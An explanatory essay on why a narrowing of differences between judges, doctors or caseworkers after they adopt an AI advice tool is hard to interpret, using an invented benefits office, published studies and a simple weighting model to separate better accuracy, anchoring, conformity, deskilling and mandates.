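# What a Fall in Variance Between Decision-Makers Shows After AI Is Adopted, and What It Does Not

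## Variance between deciders and why its fall is hard to read

In courts, hospitals and welfare offices, the outcome of a case depends partly on its facts and partly on who decides it. Researchers measure the decider's effect by comparing judges, doctors or caseworkers who handle similar cases. Many of these people now use an AI tool that estimates a risk or recommends an action, and their decisions sometimes become more alike after they start using it. This narrowing is fairly easy to measure but much harder to interpret, because people may have become better at the job or may have stopped using their own judgment, and the decision rates can look the same either way.

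In an invented benefits office, a computer assigns each new application at random to one of two caseworkers, Moreno and Platt. In the first year each decides 400 applications, and Moreno approves 70% while Platt approves 50%. The office then buys a tool that estimates how likely each applicant is to be ineligible and recommends approval or refusal. In the second year Moreno approves 63% and Platt 57%. The gap has fallen from 20 percentage points to 6, and the director wants to tell the board that decisions have become more consistent and therefore better.

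The "more consistent" part may well be right because of random assignment, which means that cases go to the deciders (the people who make the decision in each case) by lot or by a rule unrelated to the case. If a supervisor had been steering the doubtful applications to Platt, we could infer nothing about him from his lower approval rate. Under random assignment, both caseworkers get roughly the same mix of files, so a difference in their approval rates comes either from the caseworkers or from luck. With 400 files each, two caseworkers with identical habits would still commonly finish about three points apart. Between-decider variance measures how far deciders' true average decisions differ on comparable caseloads, after an analyst removes this chance variation. Moreno and Platt's 20-point gap is far too large to be luck, but the true gap behind the later 6 points could be close to zero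 or above 10.

The tool in this office produces a score, such as a 30% chance that the applicant is ineligible, and a recommendation, such as "refuse". Somebody had to choose the score at which the recommendation changes from approval to refusal. The Public Safety Assessment, a well-studied example from American courts, gives judges risk scores for an arrested person. A separate framework converts the scores into advice about bail, and *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) compares judges' decisions with that advice. An override is a final decision that differs from the recommendation. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, judges who received the Assessment's recommendations in an experiment followed them 70% of the time and overrode them in the remaining cases.

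If those judges had followed every recommendation, their average decisions on comparable caseloads would have been identical and between-decider variance would have been zero, whether the tool was excellent or useless. The director therefore needs other evidence for the conclusion "therefore better."

Deciders can also differ in two ways that a single approval rate does not separate. One is the threshold, the level of estimated risk at which a decider acts. Moreno and Platt might agree on every applicant's risk but decide some cases differently because Platt refuses at 25% and Moreno at 40%. The other is skill, meaning how well a decider ranks cases by the outcome that matters, whatever the threshold.

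### Level, pattern and occasion

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021), which defines noise as unwanted variability in judgments of the same problem and divides it into three kinds.

Level noise is a difference in average severity between deciders. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives the example of judges who are consistently harsher or more lenient when sentencing bank robbers. Pattern noise is a difference in which cases deciders treat severely. Two insurance underwriters may charge similar premiums overall but price a particular policy very differently. Occasion noise is variation within one person, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

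The gap between Moreno and Platt is a difference in level, but average approval rates can miss pattern noise completely. If half the applicants are self-employed and half are recent arrivals in the district, Moreno might approve 80% of the self-employed and 40% of the new arrivals, while Platt does the reverse. Both would approve 60% overall, so the measured gap would be zero, even though each applicant would be twice as likely to be approved by one as by the other. Simple Justice's *The Sound of Uniqueness* (2021) reproduces a passage in which Kahneman and his co-authors describe differing patterns of assessment as usually the largest source of noise.

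Occasion noise mostly averages out over a large caseload, and an analyst who compares yearly rates will treat it as chance. It can still matter a good deal to the person whose case is decided on a bad afternoon. Benani and colleagues (2026) propose estimators that would detect it in prescribing records, to complement existing work on differences between physicians, in *How to measure intra-physician variability in clinical decision-making?*

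Variability can be seen through a lottery over real cases or through what Kahneman and his co-authors call a noise audit, in which many deciders judge the same realistic case. A 1981 study of this type gave 208 federal judges the same 16 cases. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave physicians difficult written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Each physician decided one randomly chosen case without AI advice. Across physicians, these unaided decisions included an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, out of 14 to 16 on offer. The physicians disagreed widely, but one unaided answer from each cannot separate a stable personal pattern from a passing whim. Audits can reveal pattern noise that average rates do not, but people may judge a written case differently from a live one.

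### Two quick readings

People usually interpret a fall in variance in one of two ways. The first treats variability as error, so less of it is progress. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman tells Nesterak that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, where bias is the average error and noise is the spread of the errors around that average. Reducing noise therefore lowers total error just as surely as an equal reduction in bias. *Governing by Algorithm?* (Sunstein, 2022) applies the point to public agencies, arguing that algorithms eliminate noise and to that extent prevent unequal treatment and reduce errors.

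There is also a fairness argument that does not depend on the arithmetic. Sunstein said on a University of Chicago podcast that a system should not give people good or bad luck "just by virtue of the decision-maker". *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* (2021), an extract from the book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, cites research on patent applications in which the chance assignment of an examiner significantly affected whether the office granted the patent. Institutions are often unaware of this variability. Kahneman told Issues in Science and Technology (2022) that variability among the underwriters at one insurance company was close to 50%, about five times what people there expected.

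This hope persists in medicine. Ostrovsky, Haran and Novack (2026) begin their July review with the old problem that two people with the same illness can get very different treatment because they saw different clinicians. They note that this has gone on for over fifty years despite long efforts at standardization. AI, they write, "seemed to promise a fix", since an algorithm would give the same answer every time and randomized trials showed that AI assistance improved clinicians' performance on average. But clinicians can still accept or reject the algorithm's answer, and their average performance can improve whether the differences between them grow, shrink or stay the same. Sunstein's claim has the same limit, because an algorithm removes noise between deciders when it decides alone, but forty doctors who only take its advice may still differ widely.

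Under the error equation, less noise means less error only if squared bias rises by less than squared noise falls. Suppose an applicant's true risk of ineligibility is 30%. Without the tool, Moreno estimates 20% and Platt 40%. Their errors cancel on average, so bias is zero. The spread (standard deviation) is 10 points, and mean squared error is 100. The tool then displays 45%, and the caseworkers estimate 44% and 46%. The spread falls to 1 point, but bias rises to 15 points, so mean squared error more than doubles, to 15² + 1² = 226.

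The second reading treats variability as a sign of human judgment, and so treats its fall as a loss. *The Sound of Uniqueness*, a post on a criminal defence lawyer's blog, argues that noise reduction creates consistency "at the expense of individualized assessment" and reduces complicated decisions to their lowest common denominator. Many judges seem to agree. Kahneman told Nesterak that judges regard their individual sense of justice as the proper measuring instrument, and that they were happier once the federal sentencing guidelines no longer bound them, even though noise returned to roughly its old level.

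A version of this reading also appears in research on AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in a hospital system that had introduced a tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Years later, some radiologists still rejected half of the clots the tool flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. The paper takes this persistent disagreement as a sign that professional judgment still plays an important role. That may be so, but Kahneman could have described the same spread as noise, and the rejection rates alone would not show who was right.

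Both readings claim too much in their simple forms. The sepsis experiment is evidence against the view that all disagreement reflects wisdom. Unaided physicians chose an optimal treatment only 47.1% of the time, as judged by a panel of five experts. With 7.7 treatments in play per case, much of the variety in their choices was probably error. Evidence from the courts weakens the opposite view. *Man and machine* describes research in which some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they were better at picking out the relevant parts of information that the algorithm lacked. With a sample of 62 judges, this is only suggestive. Still, if such judges exist, a tool that made them decide more like their colleagues would reduce variance and make their decisions worse.

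The more careful people on each side concede a fair amount to the other. Kahneman's definition covers only unwanted variability, above all in organizations that intend to decide consistently, and he told Nesterak that he would not want identical film reviewers, or identical members of a team chosen for its mix of expertise. In *An exchange of letters on the role of noise in collective intelligence* (Kahneman, Krakauer and colleagues, 2022), he and his co-authors debated with two other scientists whether noise inhibits collective intelligence or helps a group discover good solutions. The defence lawyer grants that a balanced bench is no comfort to a defendant, who gets only one judge. So the disagreement is largely about how much of the variability in a given workplace is worth keeping. To judge a fall in variance, one has to know which part of the variability was lost, and that depends on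 how the fall came about.

### Five causes

Five causes could have brought Moreno and Platt closer together:

- With better accuracy, the score gives the caseworkers information they lacked, and they converge because both make fewer mistakes.
- Anchoring moves their judgments toward the displayed score by more than the information in it warrants.
- In defensive conformity, they agree with the tool to avoid blame while privately holding another view.
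- Deskilling is a loss of unaided ability through reliance on the tool, which leaves the caseworkers with fewer independent opinions to disagree about.
- A mandate is a rule, target or approval requirement that limits their departures from the tool, whatever they think.

The first of these can happen. In *Bridging the experience gap*, a controlled study of anaesthesiologists, juniors working alone averaged 61.7 for accuracy and seniors 91.7. Juniors who had help from a language model averaged 86.0, which reduced the gap from 30 points to less than 6. The researchers could tell that the gap shrank because the juniors' answers improved, since they had graded the answers. A benefits office that knows only its approval rates could not tell whether a smaller gap between its staff came from better decisions.

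Experiments also support anchoring. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) cites evidence that people follow an algorithm's advice more closely when they see it at the start than when they first make a provisional judgment of their own. The paper also uses a formal model to show how a recommendation can change what a decider wants to avoid, even if it barely changes what they believe. A judge who sees the advice "detain" may think no worse of the defendant but find the prospect of a mistaken release harder to bear. It would be hard to tell this from a change in belief by looking only at the decisions.

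Several causes can operate at once, even in one small office. Moreno's approval rate might have fallen because she learned from the scores that she was overlooking a common sign of ineligibility. Platt's might have risen because, after a complaint about his refusals, he began to approve whatever the tool advised him to approve. Half of the convergence would then come from better accuracy and half from defensive conformity, but no one could work out that split from the 6-point gap alone.

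Real deployments have produced this sort of ambiguity already. In the radiology study, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the tool flagged during its first year and 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two explanations: the radiologists learned when the tool was right, or they gradually deferred to it. Both could be true of the same radiologist, who might have learned to trust the tool on obvious clots and stopped looking hard at the faint ones. (The figure tracks disagreement with the tool, which can fall without radiologists becoming any more like each other.)

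Advice can also widen the spread between deciders. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports an experiment in which doctors chose drug and fluid doses. Prescriptions varied less from doctor to doctor when the recommended dose was lower than what unadvised doctors gave, and more when it was higher. The pattern was the same whether the advice came from an AI or a peer, so at least some of the change in variance after an AI tool is adopted may have little to do with AI.

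A narrower spread of decisions does not by itself show what caused it or whether patients did better. *Real-world implementation of AI-assisted starting gonadotropin dosing in routine ovarian stimulation* compared fertility patients whose doctors used a dosing tool with similar patients whose doctors did not. Starting doses varied much less in the AI-assisted group. The researchers detected no difference in live births, but they warn that their sample could not rule out an important one. The doctors who used the tool also differed from the others in experience, and the study could not separate the effect of experience from that of the tool. The narrower spread might reflect the software, the experience of the doctors who used it, closer supervision, or the way the clinic allocated patients. The researchers say that testing whether the tool makes up for inexperience would require varying its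 use among doctors with the same amount of experience.

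## Checking what has shrunk

In the invented benefits office, the gap between Moreno's and Platt's approval rates fell from 20 percentage points to 6. Such a gap can shrink for several reasons even if both caseworkers decide exactly as before. It can also shrink while they disagree about more applicants than they used to. Most of the checks for these possibilities need only ordinary case records, so it makes sense to do them before considering skill or anchoring as explanations.

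### The same cases and the same people

Random assignment makes Moreno's files comparable with Platt's in the same year, but it doesn't make this year's files comparable with last year's. Suppose the two caseworkers agree on every clear application and differ only on doubtful ones, which Moreno approves 40 percentage points more often. If doubtful files make up half the caseload, the overall gap is 20 points. If their share then drops to 15%, perhaps because the new software prompts applicants for missing documents, the gap drops to 6 points although neither caseworker has changed. Conversely, if the office uses the software to approve easy files automatically, its staff are left with the hard ones, which can hide a real convergence.

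To check for this, an analyst can sort both years' files into types, using facts the office recorded before anyone received the case. The analyst then measures the gap within each type for each year and averages the gaps, weighting each type by its share of the first year's files. The tool's score can help define the types if someone also computes it for the old files.

The office may no longer assign applications at random. If it starts sending high-risk applications to its most experienced caseworker, a difference in approval rates no longer measures a difference between caseworkers. Comparing the applications each caseworker received in each period will catch the obvious changes. Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, dealt with subtler problems when they studied asylum applications filed in American immigration courts between 2007 and 2014. They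 compared each judge only with colleagues scheduled to be in court on the same day, because judges who never served together could not have been assigned the same case. They excluded people who applied for asylum after learning which judge they had, since some might have applied only because the judge was lenient.

They also found that in 28.7% of cases one judge presided over the first proceeding and another over the last. They attributed the outcome to the first judge, whom the lottery had picked. An office with an AI tool would be wise to do the same. If a supervisor takes over every file on which Platt wants to override the tool, and the records list the supervisor as the decider, Platt will look far more willing to follow the tool than he is.

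Turnover can change the spread even when the lottery works perfectly, and the immigration courts have since become an extreme example. Firings and resignations removed 279 judges in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, according to *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), an analysis by the nonprofit data project TRAC. Only 43% of the judges who decided asylum cases in fiscal 2026 had served before the change of administration. If these courts had adopted an AI tool in 2025, a narrower spread between judges could have come entirely from who left and who replaced them.

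The usual way to remove the effect of turnover is to follow only the people who were there throughout. TRAC did this for 130 judges and found that three-quarters of them denied a larger share of applications in 2026 than in 2021, with an average increase of 33 percentage points. So turnover does not explain the whole shift. TRAC also lists immigration policy, the types of cases and the number of applicants in detention among the things that affect denial rates, so the increase does not show that the remaining judges simply became harsher. People who stay may also differ from people who leave, so a result for those who stayed may not hold for the whole office.

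Workload was changing in these courts at the same time. The Executive Office for Immigration Review, which runs them, announced a record of nearly 974,000 completed cases in the 2026 fiscal year (EOIR, 2026). Decision-makers who have ten minutes per file instead of thirty may all rely on the same two or three facts and so decide more alike, with or without a tool. Comparing weeks with similar workloads before and after adoption helps separate this effect from the tool's.

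Caseload also affects the raw variance, because approval rates measured on fewer files vary more by chance, so an analyst must remove chance variation from both periods. Suppose an office has many caseworkers whose true approval rates have a standard deviation of 5 points around 50% in both years. If each decides 100 files in the first year and 400 in the second, the standard error of each measured rate falls from about 5 points to 2.5. The raw variance would then fall by more than a third, from about 50 (5² + 5²) to 31.25 (5² + 2.5²), even though no caseworker had changed. Walters (2024), in *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics*, corrects for this by subtracting the average squared standard error from the raw variance, which gives 25 in both years. Correcting only the second year would make the apparent fall larger, from 50 to 25.

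### Equal rates and equal decisions

Even if the fall remains after all of this, it is only a fall in the difference between average rates. Suppose two caseworkers, A and B, each decide the same 100 applications, once before they get the tool and once after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 50 | 40 |
| Only A approves | 20 | 20 |
| Only B approves | 0 | 20 |
| Neither approves | 30 | 20 |
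| Gap in approval rates | 20 points | 0 points |
| Cases on which they disagree | 20 | 40 |

Before the tool is adopted, A approves 70 applications and B approves 50 of those 70. Afterwards, each approves 60, but only 40 of these are the same applications. A difference in pattern has replaced the difference in level. Someone who looked only at approval rates would report perfect consistency, even though the number of applicants whose result depends on who decides their case has doubled from 20 to 40.

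In a real office each application normally goes to one person, so nobody sees the middle rows of this table. In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, Fischman calculates how far two deciders could disagree, given only their rates. The share of cases on which they disagree is at least the gap between their approval rates, and at most the sum of their approval rates or the sum of their refusal rates, whichever is smaller. For A and B this gives a range of 20% to 80% before the tool and 0% to 80% after it. Fischman points out that before-and-after ranges will typically overlap like this, and that when they do, the rates cannot show whether a reform made decisions more or less consistent.

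US Supreme Court justices vote on the same cases, so their actual disagreement can be compared with the range their voting rates allow. Between 2000 and 2009, Justice Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Justice Ginsburg 62%. Those rates alone would allow them to disagree in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases, and they actually disagreed in 41%. Most pairs of decision-makers are probably also closer to the bottom of their range, since people in the same job tend to share some idea of what a strong case looks like. But how close they are can change when an AI tool is adopted, and this change would not be visible in the rates.

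### Measuring patterns when each case has one decider

Comparing rates within types of case can reveal disagreement that overall rates hide. For example, if Moreno favours the self-employed and Platt favours new arrivals, these leanings can cancel out in their overall rates. Fischman shows that splitting cases in this way never widens the range of possible disagreement and often narrows it. However, rates vary more by chance in smaller groups. Dividing 400 files into ten equal types leaves 40 of each, and two caseworkers with identical habits would commonly differ by about nine points within a type, compared with three overall. The analyst should therefore choose the types before looking at the results and apply the chance correction within each one.

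Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, used a computer to search for the types of case. They used 22,361 bail cases that 21 magistrates had decided in Harris County, Texas. In each case the magistrate either granted a personal bond, which requires no cash payment for release, or set a cash amount. The researchers fitted small decision trees (short chains of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age and past warrants) to each magistrate's decisions, then looked for conditions under which two magistrates' trees predicted different decisions. For one pair, the predictions differed in 94% of cases with a defendant aged 24 or younger.

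They also matched similar cases directly. The same magistrate gave similar cases the same outcome 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. This suggests that who decided mattered a great deal. But because even the same magistrate sometimes decided similar cases differently, some disagreement would remain if every magistrate had the same habits.

I would not be the only reader to hesitate over the exact numbers.

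The 94% comes from comparing models of the magistrates, who never decided each other's cases. Matched cases can differ in ways the records omit, such as how violent an assault was. Manchanda and colleagues also removed the roughly 18% of cases that no good tree could predict, which probably makes each magistrate look more consistent than they were. They describe 55% as close to random guessing, but magistrates granted personal bonds in only 17.5% of the cases in the full dataset. Two magistrates who granted bonds at random at that rate would agree about 71% of the time, so the right benchmark is unclear. The search for rules is still useful because running it on cases from before and after a tool's arrival would show where deciders had converged.

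The more direct method is to have a second person decide a sample of cases without seeing the first decision. With a random sample of 200 cases from each period, the office could estimate the disagreement rate to within about 7 percentage points, easily enough to distinguish A and B's 20% from their 40%. The office has to collect the earlier sample before the tool arrives, because caseworkers who have used the tool for a year cannot go back to deciding as they did without it. Giving some people their own old cases again also helps the analyst see how much of the disagreement is occasion noise.

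The weakness of this method is that the second decision has no consequences. Fischman lists the usual objections to surveys of judges: the judges hear no advocates, write no opinion and affect nobody's life. He considers sentencing councils more credible. Judges on these councils independently recommend sentences for real offenders, then discuss their recommendations with colleagues.

An analyst can learn more when several people handle the same case, as a video-labelling experiment shows. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, asked 18 people to mark events in surveillance-style clips and label them as normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five clips with AI suggestions on screen and five without, and six people labelled each clip. Chance-adjusted agreement between pairs of annotators was 0.67 with the suggestions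 and 0.62 without. Alignment with the human consensus barely changed, at 0.64 with the suggestions and 0.63 without.

The experiment doesn't quite show that people moved closer to each other without moving closer to the right answer, because the consensus for each clip included the annotation under test, as well as annotations that other people had made with AI help. The breakdown by type of disagreement is more informative. With suggestions, the spread in where annotators marked the end of an event fell by about 42%, the variety of their event labels hardly changed, and they differed more in how many separate events they marked. An overall agreement score would have hidden these opposite changes.

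Getting a second decision on old court files may be impractical. Auerbach and Sobel therefore distinguish disparity, which is how much the chance of a grant differs between the assigned judge and an eligible colleague, from agreement, which is the chance that both would reach the same result. Under their assumptions, the records are enough to calculate disparity but give only a range for agreement, which was 62.7% to 88.4% across the 16 largest courts. Getting a single figure requires an assumption about evidence that the judges saw but the records omit. Agreement was 78.2% if that evidence aligned judges' decisions about as much as the recorded facts did, and 73% if it did not align them any further.

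Auerbach and Sobel conclude that earlier researchers exaggerated the inconsistency of these courts. They are partly right, since some of that work treated gaps between the most extreme judges as if they measured typical disagreement. Even so, agreement of 78.2% means that another judge would have changed the result in more than one case in five. Their "not granted" category also includes withdrawn, abandoned and otherwise closed applications, and only 10.3% of all applications ended in a denial. The method is also harder to use for studying an AI tool, because the tool gives every decision-maker the same new information. An assumption about shared evidence that was reasonable before adoption may therefore be wrong afterwards.

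### The scale of the gap

A gap in percentage points also depends on the base rate, which here is the office's overall rate of approval. The odds of approval are the chance of approval divided by the chance of refusal, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Suppose one decider sits half a log-odds unit above the office's base rate and another sits half a unit below. If the base rate is 50%, they approve about 62% and 38% of cases. If it falls to 10% and they stay half a unit either side of it, they approve about 15% and 6%. The gap has fallen from 24 points to 9, and the variance by about 86%, but the lenient decider's odds of approving are still 2.7 times the strict one's.

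This can easily happen in practice. TRAC reports that the national asylum grant rate fell from over 50% earlier in President Biden's term to 5.5% in June 2026. At a grant rate near 5.5%, the gap between these two deciders would be only about 5 points.

The asylum study shows why it helps to look at both scales. Average disparity was 21 points in New York, where judges granted 55.8% of applications, and 5.8 points in West Los Angeles, where they granted 8.8%. Dividing each disparity by p(1 − p), where p is the court's grant rate, converts it roughly into log-odds. This gives about 0.85 for New York and 0.7 for West Los Angeles, so most of the apparent difference between the two courts disappears. Judges in Baltimore do seem to have been more alike. They granted 30.8% of applications, with an average disparity of only 4.8 points, or about 0.2 in log-odds.

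The right scale depends on the purpose. Percentage points show how many people's results depend on which decider they draw, and a fall from 24 to 9 in every hundred is a real gain for an office that cares about this. But in relative terms, the draw now matters more to people hoping for approval. Their chance was 1.6 times as high with the lenient decider when the base rate was 50%, and is 2.5 times as high now that the base rate is 10%.

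Measures of agreement have the same problem. Two people who each approve half of all cases at random will agree 50% of the time, but if they each approve only 10%, they will agree 82% of the time. Auerbach and Sobel found that agreement tended to be highest in the courts that granted the fewest applications. If a tool leads an office to refuse nearly everyone, its staff will agree more often even if they have no common view of who deserves approval.

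A change in the base rate cannot explain why Moreno's and Platt's approval rates moved closer together, because their combined approval rate was 60% in both years. The gap between them shrank in log-odds (from about 0.85 to 0.25) as well as in percentage points.

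## How five causes produce the same fall

A fall in variance that survives all of these checks could still have any of five causes: better accuracy, anchoring, defensive conformity, deskilling or a mandate. A small model puts numbers on each cause and helps show what an analyst would have to measure besides the variance.

### A model of one estimate

The model applies to numerical judgments, such as a caseworker's estimate of the percentage risk that an applicant is ineligible. Before decision-makers have the tool, each one's estimate is the true value plus a personal lean and a case-level error. The lean is the same in every case and corresponds to level noise. The case-level error varies from case to case and combines pattern noise and occasion noise.

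Once the tool arrives, everyone sees the same score for a given case and files a weighted average:

filed estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × score

The weight w is 0 for a decider who ignores the score and 1 for a decider who copies it. The score is also the true value plus an error, so

filed estimate = true value + (1 − w) × lean + (1 − w) × case-level error + w × score error

Averaging one decider's filed estimates over a large, randomly assigned caseload roughly cancels the case-level errors. The true values and score errors average about the same for every decider, because the caseloads are comparable. Only (1 − w) × lean still differs between deciders. Since variance is in squared units, the variance from leans falls to (1 − w)² of its old value.

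That expression does not include the score's accuracy. If the deciders gave random numbers the same weight as a perfect score, their averages would move together exactly as much.

People give some weight even to advice they have reason to doubt. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets and found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, and 48% when it suggested high quality. In the model, even the lower figure would cut the variance of leans by more than half.

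Some evidence from AI tools points to a weight near 0.5. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI prediction. An equation much like the one above fitted best with a weight of 0.55 on the expert's first estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. The 0.44 may overstate the AI's influence. Even an expert who ignored the AI would not repeat the first estimate exactly, and because the equation leaves out the true percentage, the AI's weight includes some of what the expert saw independently. In a forecasting game with 69 participants, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, found that people who saw recommendations from two AI sources kept only about a third of the weight on their own first forecast.

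### Good scores and bad scores

Suppose the deciders' leans have a variance of 4 and their case-level errors a variance of 12, and all errors are independent and average zero. Without the tool, mean squared error is 4 + 12 = 16, so a typical estimate misses by about 4 percentage points. When the deciders give the tool's score half the weight, the variance of leans falls from 4 to 1.

Whether total error falls or rises depends on the variance of the score's errors. If that variance is 9, mean squared error falls from 16 to 0.25 × 16 + 0.25 × 9 = 6.25. If it is 64, mean squared error rises to 0.25 × 16 + 0.25 × 64 = 20. The deciders' averages converge by the same amount in both cases, although error falls by more than half in the first and rises by a quarter in the second.

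The model also helps separate better accuracy from anchoring by showing how much weight a score warrants. Liu and Sinchaisri assume that people weight each source by how precise they believe it to be. If these deciders knew the true precision, they would give the score a weight of 16 / (16 + score-error variance), which is 0.64 for the accurate score in the first office and 0.2 for the inaccurate one in the second. The deciders in both offices give it a weight of 0.5, which is a little too low in the first office but far too high in the second, so only the second office shows anchoring.

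Anchoring can still leave people better off than they were without the tool, so better outcomes don't rule it out. With a score-error variance of 20, the warranted weight is about 0.44. A weight of 0.5 is therefore slightly too high, but total error still falls from 16 to 9. At that weight, total error rises only if the score-error variance exceeds 48, three times the deciders' own error variance.

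### Errors that everyone shares

The tool also introduces common error, which is the same mistake made by several deciders on the same case. The model starts with none because each decider's errors are independent of the others'. Once all the deciders use the score, half of its error enters every estimate they file. Common error then accounts for 2.25 of the total error of 6.25 with the accurate score, and 16 of the total of 20 with the inaccurate one.

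This matters when an institution relies on several opinions to cancel out mistakes. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) shows that averaging removes independent errors but leaves shared ones. In one of its calculations, twelve evaluators with very similar biases remove bias only about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would.

Because of this effect, a tool that makes every member of a committee more accurate can make the committee's average less accurate. If twelve unaided deciders average their estimates, the mean squared error is 16/12, or about 1.3. With the accurate score, it is 4/12 + 2.25, or about 2.6. In this example, the score increases the error of any committee of six or more.

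Common error also makes a second opinion less useful to the person being judged. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes how competing firms that rely on one model can all reject the same person, so applying elsewhere protects applicants less than it seems to. But Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt whether using a single algorithm makes it more likely that some people are rejected everywhere.

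In the model, a shared score can make it less or more likely that two deciders make the same error, depending on how accurate the score is. If errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a 5% chance that two deciders without the tool would both wrongly refuse an applicant whose true risk is 3 points below the office's refusal threshold. With the accurate score, that chance falls to 3% because each decider makes fewer errors. With the inaccurate score, it rises to 17%.

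Shared errors have appeared in medical experiments with AI tools. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists graded 115 throat biopsies with and without a tool. With the tool, chance-adjusted agreement between pairs rose from 0.616 to 0.736, and accuracy on invasive cancers also rose. However, pathologists using the tool still missed a cancer 35 times. The tool had missed it too in 19 of those cases, all from the same six slides. The tool did not necessarily cause every miss, since the six slides were hard to read and pathologists had also missed the cancer on two of them without it.

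A tool can reduce common error if people were already making the same mistakes. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, trained medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from 30 scans, with 84 novices in each group. When a novice without AI misread a scan, on average about 47 of the other 83 had misread it too. With AI on screen, this fell to about 26. If mistakes had been spread evenly over the scans, the lower error rate alone would have reduced the number only from about 27 to 20. The novices without AI had probably been misreading the same scans, and the tool helped with many of them.

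The basic model leaves this out because it treats deciders' errors as independent. If deciders already share an error with a variance of 9, and the score has an unrelated error with the same variance, giving the score half the weight cuts the variance of their shared error from 9 to 4.5.

Buying different tools for different offices may not make their errors much more independent. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested three older language models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because any two forecasters who give an event a 60% chance will be wrong by the same amount whatever happens.

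### Three more ways from 4 to 1

The same fall can occur while deciders lose skill. Suppose deciders who have used the accurate score for years become worse at reading files, and the variance of their case-level errors rises from 12 to 30. Their leans are unchanged and they still give the score half the weight, so the variance of leans in their filed estimates is again 1. Total error is 0.25 × 34 + 0.25 × 9 = 10.75, still well below the original 16. But if the tool breaks down, error rises to 34, more than twice the level before the office bought the tool. The deciders converge here because they give weight to the score, and their loss of skill is a side effect. If they noticed their decline and relied on the score even more, their averages would converge further.

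How often this happens is uncertain. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses a study of colonoscopies done without AI, in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before an AI tool became routine and in 22.4% afterwards. Only nineteen doctors took part, and the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found, in a randomized experiment with 354 people, that access to an AI assistant for fraction problems impaired later performance without it. By contrast, the novices studied by He and colleagues did better unaided on later scans if they had used AI on earlier ones.

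Good results with a tool are weak evidence of skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who used AI on logic puzzles later did worse alone than their assisted results suggested, while those who had not used it did better than their earlier results suggested.

In defensive conformity, the deciders' private estimates do not change, so the variance of their private leans remains 4. But they file a number halfway between their own estimate and the score, perhaps because departing from a recommendation can trigger an audit or a backlash, as *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* suggests. Their filed estimates have a lean variance of 1 and a total error of 6.25 or 20, depending on the score, the same as if they had been persuaded.

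Suppose a mandate makes the accurate score final in a random half of cases, and the deciders handle the other half as before. Each decider's average now contains half of the old lean, so the variance falls to 1. Total error is half of 9 plus half of 16, or 12.5, which is twice the 6.25 that comes from averaging, because the decider's and the score's errors no longer offset each other on the same case. The records would look the same if there were no mandate and the deciders chose to copy the score in a random half of cases.

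The table compares the results. The last column gives the average squared difference between two deciders' filed estimates of the same case.

| | Variance of leans, as filed | Total error | Common error | Total error without the score | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 32 |
| Better accuracy (score-error variance 9) | 1 | 6.25 | 2.25 | 16 | 8 |
| Anchoring (score-error variance 64) | 1 | 20 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
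| Deskilling (score-error variance 9) | 1 | 10.75 | 2.25 | 34 | 17 |
| Defensive conformity (score-error variance 9) | 1 | 6.25 | 2.25 | 16 | 8 |
| Mandate (score-error variance 9) | 1 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 16 | 16 |

The variance of leans is 1 for all five causes, so it cannot show which one produced the fall. Having a second person judge a sample of cases would help, because two deciders differ more on individual cases under deskilling and the mandate, but it would not distinguish better accuracy from anchoring. Better accuracy and defensive conformity have identical rows, so telling them apart would require knowing the deciders' private opinions.

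### Where the model is too simple

Real deciders give a score different weights. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites research showing that judges differ widely in how far they follow risk tools, and that judges in Kentucky ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Suppose half the deciders in the model use a weight of 0.2 and half use 0.8. The average weight is still 0.5, but the variance of leans falls only to 1.36. If the score also runs 5 points too high on average, it raises the more trusting deciders' averages more than their colleagues', and the variance between deciders' averages becomes 3.61, which removes nearly all of the convergence.

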